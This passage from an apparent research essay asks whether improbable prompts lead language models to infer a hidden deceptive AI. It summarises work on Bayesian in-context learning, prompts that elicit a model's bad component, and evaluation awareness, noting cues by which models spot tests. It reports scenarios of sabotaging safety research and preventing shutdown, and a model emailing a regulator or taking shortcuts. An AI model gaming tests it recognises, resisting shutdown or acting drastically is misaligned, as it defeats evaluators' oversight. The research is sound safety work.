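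Researchers could take a base model whose data ends in 2024 and collect two sets of texts it hasn't seen. One would contain genuine articles from 2026, and the other stories and forecasts that people wrote before the cutoff but set in 2026. The texts should cover similar subjects, with any dates inside them removed. The researchers would put a 2026 date above each text, measure how probable the model finds it, and repeat this with a 2023 date. For each set, they would then calculate:

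Gain = average log P(text | 2026 date) − average log P(text | 2023 date)

Subtracting the 2023 figure corrects for the unfamiliar names in genuine 2026 articles, which make them hard to predict under any date. A larger gain for the genuine articles means the date is moving the model towards a real future, while a larger gain for the stories means the model is treating the date as a sign of pretence. With natural logarithms, a gain of 2 for the genuine articles and 5 for the stories would mean that the date had shifted the odds towards pretence by a factor of about 20. If the two sets were too alike for the test to separate, the difference would hardly matter to users.

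The same test could compare models trained on identical data in random order, in date order and with date labels, to see whether either remedy works. It could also cover long horizons without a long wait, because researchers have already built families of small models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. If a model trained on data up to 2010 predicted genuine articles under a 2012 date but fiction under a 2020 date, its users would know roughly how far ahead they could date a request.

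## What real models conclude from implausible prompts

Every calculation so far assumes that a model treats its prompt as evidence about where the text came from, so an improbable prompt moves it towards an unusual explanation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 moderately support this assumption. But current models usually infer that somebody is testing them, and none of these experiments found a model inferring that the text came from a deceptive AI.

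### The hidden source of a text

If a prompt lists three French words with their English translations, a language model will usually translate a fourth without being told to. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this as inference about a hidden property of the document, called a concept. To predict text well during training, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. It does the same with a prompt, and in this case it infers that the document is a vocabulary list.

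*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives a formula for this idea. If z stands for a possible source, the probability of an output y after a prompt x is an average over all the sources the model knows:

P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | z) × P(z | x)

The last term is the probability of a source given the prompt, which is what Bayes' rule gave earlier for a natural world.

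The same paper considers a model that picks the single most probable source. With such a model, plausible requests would be safer than the earlier formula implies, and implausible ones more dangerous. For example, with a prior of 0.001 for a hidden AI and a condition that has a 1 in 10 chance of coming true naturally, a model that averages over sources would write a hidden AI's text in about 1% of runs, and a model that picks one source would never write it. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, those rates would be about 67% and 100%.

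The proof behind the idea is narrow because, according to *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024), it assumes data from a hidden Markov process (a chain of unseen states that produce the words), a discrete set of concepts, and a nearly infinite number of examples in the prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work that makes weaker assumptions and includes an upper limit on the model's error, which halves when the prompt doubles in length. But *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) still lists as basic problems how a model acquires its concepts and how the examples in a prompt locate the right one. Inferring that a deceptive AI controls the world the text came from is also a large step beyond inferring a vocabulary list.

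### How much text brings out a rare source

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculated how long a prompt has to be to bring out a rare source. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model sees a prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives these odds for the bad component:

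odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

This is the earlier calculation in another form, with P₋(s) = 1 for a hidden AI that meets every condition and P₊(s) = c for natural worlds.

The main theorem says that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. A prompt with this many sentences is enough:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

β is a minimum for how much evidence each sentence from the bad component gives, on average, that the bad component wrote it. If β is 1, such a sentence is typically at least 2.7 times more likely to come from the bad component than from the good one. ε is the remaining gap in behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the lengths are as follows:

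| Weight of the bad component (α) | Sentences if β = 1 | Sentences if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 18 | 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 25 | 5 |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer therefore adds only about seven sentences in the first case and one or two in the second.

The theorem assumes that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text gets, and that the bad one behaves badly after any prompt. A hidden AI fits neither assumption well, because it could write exactly as people do whenever that helped it. Its β on ordinary text would then be close to zero, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Also, a prompt that is equally improbable under both components, such as one reporting an unexpected election result, doesn't change the odds between them.

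Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy trained to behave badly as a substitute for the bad component. The original model started to behave like the copy after about three sentences of the copy's text, roughly as they had estimated. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract a model's real components. The prompts were examples of bad behaviour, so a model that simply continues in the style of its prompt might have given the same result. The experiment shows that a model can quickly start producing a rare kind of text, but it doesn't test whether an implausible claim would cause this.

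### How often models suspect a test

Research on evaluation awareness gives more direct evidence, because it examines what models make of the situation in their prompt.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They used Petri, a tool in which a second model plays the users and makes up the results of the first model's actions. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

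Models often mentioned that the situation might not be real and later worked as though it were, so a mention does not show that a model had reached that conclusion. They were more suspicious of safety research than of general AI research, such as improving a model's maths. This matters to people who want a model to continue safety research, although the safety tasks were unusually sensitive. Some involved making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or changing the model that was doing the work.

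Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues therefore showed them pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also asked models about individual transcripts, using prompts from "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (Needham et al., 2025). When both transcripts in a pair showed ordinary coding work, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high.

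Later models still notice tests. In the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, with only modest effects on behaviour. It called the rates of both in Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". It also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had.

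OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to consider evaluation awareness when its alignment tests show no failures. The card has a separate category, "verbalized metagaming", for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

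These figures don't form a trend, because they come from different scenarios and ways of counting. Even two measures of the same model can disagree. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors on one measure, while data from Petri pointed the other way. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says Opus 4.6 could still often distinguish tests from real use.

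### What makes a situation look unreal

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of coding sessions, one simulated and one real, and had it choose the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it chooses the simulated session, and a perfect imitation should score about 50%. When Sonnet correctly identified a simulation, its reasons included a transcript that was "too clean", a user who behaved unrealistically, artificial pressure, and inconsistent tool results.

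All of these come from the simulated environment, which Souly and colleagues distinguish from features of the task itself, such as unusually high stakes. The same distinction applies to conditioning prompts. A fake newspaper may be implausible because its layout is wrong, which is a problem with the environment. Even with a perfect layout, it would be implausible if it announced a complete solution to alignment, which is a problem with the task.

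When a model correctly identifies a test, we learn little about how it would explain a real but surprising prompt. Kissane and colleagues therefore also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other. It ranked conversations with harmful requests as the least realistic, those with people in unusual or vulnerable situations in the middle, and ordinary coding sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

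This is the best evidence here that unusual content can lead a model to a false explanation. However, the instructions said that one transcript in each pair was a test, so Sonnet had to pick one. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 simply answered real harmful requests, they mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time.

### Making the situation more believable

If implausibility causes the suspicion, making a scenario more realistic should reduce it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on ten models. One was a classifier that rejected unrealistic messages before the tested model saw them. The other was rewriting the scenarios by hand to add more background and specific, varied names and places. On Claude models, the classifier reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the rewriting by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

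Kissane and colleagues gave the model running the simulation real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a coding task, this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where a model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting that story raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewrite raised it only to 19.3%. Real details did little for an implausible story, which supports the earlier point that naming a real organisation can't make an extraordinary claim believable.

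Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated message before it was sent. The simulator produced several versions, and the copy chose the one most like real use. The results for 149 scenarios were as follows:

| Tested model | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
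|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised the simulation over 90% of the time. In coding scenarios, running the tested model inside real coding software raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%.

The most realistic simulations began with real text. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut genuine coding sessions partway through and had a model continue them towards a test. These continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for simulations written from scratch. The comparison used only ten original sessions. The simulated part also had at most three exchanges, so much of the realism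 may come from the genuine text.

In five of the 900 continuations, the tested models expressed uncertainty about whether they were in a test, and in none did they express certainty that they were. Kimi K3 wrote that a locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism" and that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". This is the closest experiment to present-day anchoring, and it suggests that continuing a real document works better than inventing a whole one.

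It is less clear that greater realism changes what models do. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The changes in the table are hard to attribute to the models' beliefs, because the more realistic scenarios also differed in other ways. For example, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps in the original scenarios, such as emailing a regulator, but the realistic versions removed the extreme situations that led it to do so.

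A model's beliefs about its situation can still affect its work. Fortune (2025) describes how Sonnet 4.5 sometimes rushed or left tasks unfinished when it thought it was running out of space for text. The company Cognition turned on a mode with room for a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them. The model then believed it had plenty of space and stopped taking shortcuts.

### Why the answer is usually a test

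Bayes' rule can explain these results even if the models had no special training. Suppose a model expects 5% of its conversations to be tests, and a dramatic scenario appears in one in ten tests but only one in 10,000 real conversations. A conversation with that scenario is then about 98% likely to be a test. Developers run many dramatic tests, but a model has no confirmed cases to learn from in which a hidden AI arranged a model's prompts. A model that reasoned exactly as the theory describes would therefore often suspect a test before it suspected a hidden AI.

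A model could also have learned to associate certain features with tests, without considering what else might explain them. Developers train models on many artificial, automatically graded tasks, so a neat problem with an obvious temptation may just resemble those tasks. Most of the models in these experiments are post-trained, which makes this explanation hard to rule out.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a difference between test prompts and real conversations in the internal activity of all six open models they studied. They also examined two Olmo models at several stages of training. The base versions already showed the difference, and it became clearer after the models had learned to follow instructions.

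This means that a model can distinguish tests from conversations without being trained on graded tasks. It could have learned the difference from tests published on the web. But the test prompts came from standard benchmarks and the real ones from a collection of chats, so the measurement may partly reflect differences in style. The internal signal also hardly predicted when a model would mention a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness.

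Researchers could separate inference from association by varying how common tests are. They could continue training one copy of a base model on documents in which an invented company tests its models constantly, and another copy on documents in which it almost never does. They would then give both copies the same strange request from that company. If the model infers the source of the request, the first copy should be more likely to treat it as a test. If the model only recognises the look of a test, both copies should react the same way.

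### A test of the hidden-AI claim

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a model predicted a deceptive AI because a condition was improbable. The studies above weren't designed to test for this. They also mostly used assistants choosing how to act, whereas the theory concerns a predictor inferring who wrote a document.

A direct test could use a small model trained from scratch on documents about invented countries. In 99% of the countries, honest engineers write all the technical reports. In the other 1%, a hidden AI controls what gets published and always recommends a particular blue valve, which honest engineers never mention. Some documents explain that this AI fakes whatever achievement outsiders hope to read about.

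The achievements would differ in how often honest engineers manage them. The researchers would then give the model the title of a report from a country it had never seen, and count how often its continuation recommended the blue valve. The formula from the earlier calculation predicts:

| Achievement in the title | Chance in an honest country | Predicted share with the blue valve |
|---|---|---|
| A better pump | 1 in 2 | 2% |
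| A new kind of engine | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| A working fusion reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The training data must not contain any of the AI's reports on engines or reactors. Otherwise, the model could simply learn that reactor reports mention the valve, without inferring anything about their author. The researchers would also need a control, such as an equally rare achievement that the documents say the AI never fakes. Prompts about that achievement should not make the valve more common. If the researchers made hidden AIs ten times rarer, the engine figure should fall from 50% to about 9%.

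A small model might fail because it can't combine facts from different documents, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. If improbable titles never made the valve more common, even in models that could answer direct questions about the hidden AI, that would be good evidence against the theory for models of this kind. If the effect appeared only in the larger models, today's lack of examples would be much less reassuring.
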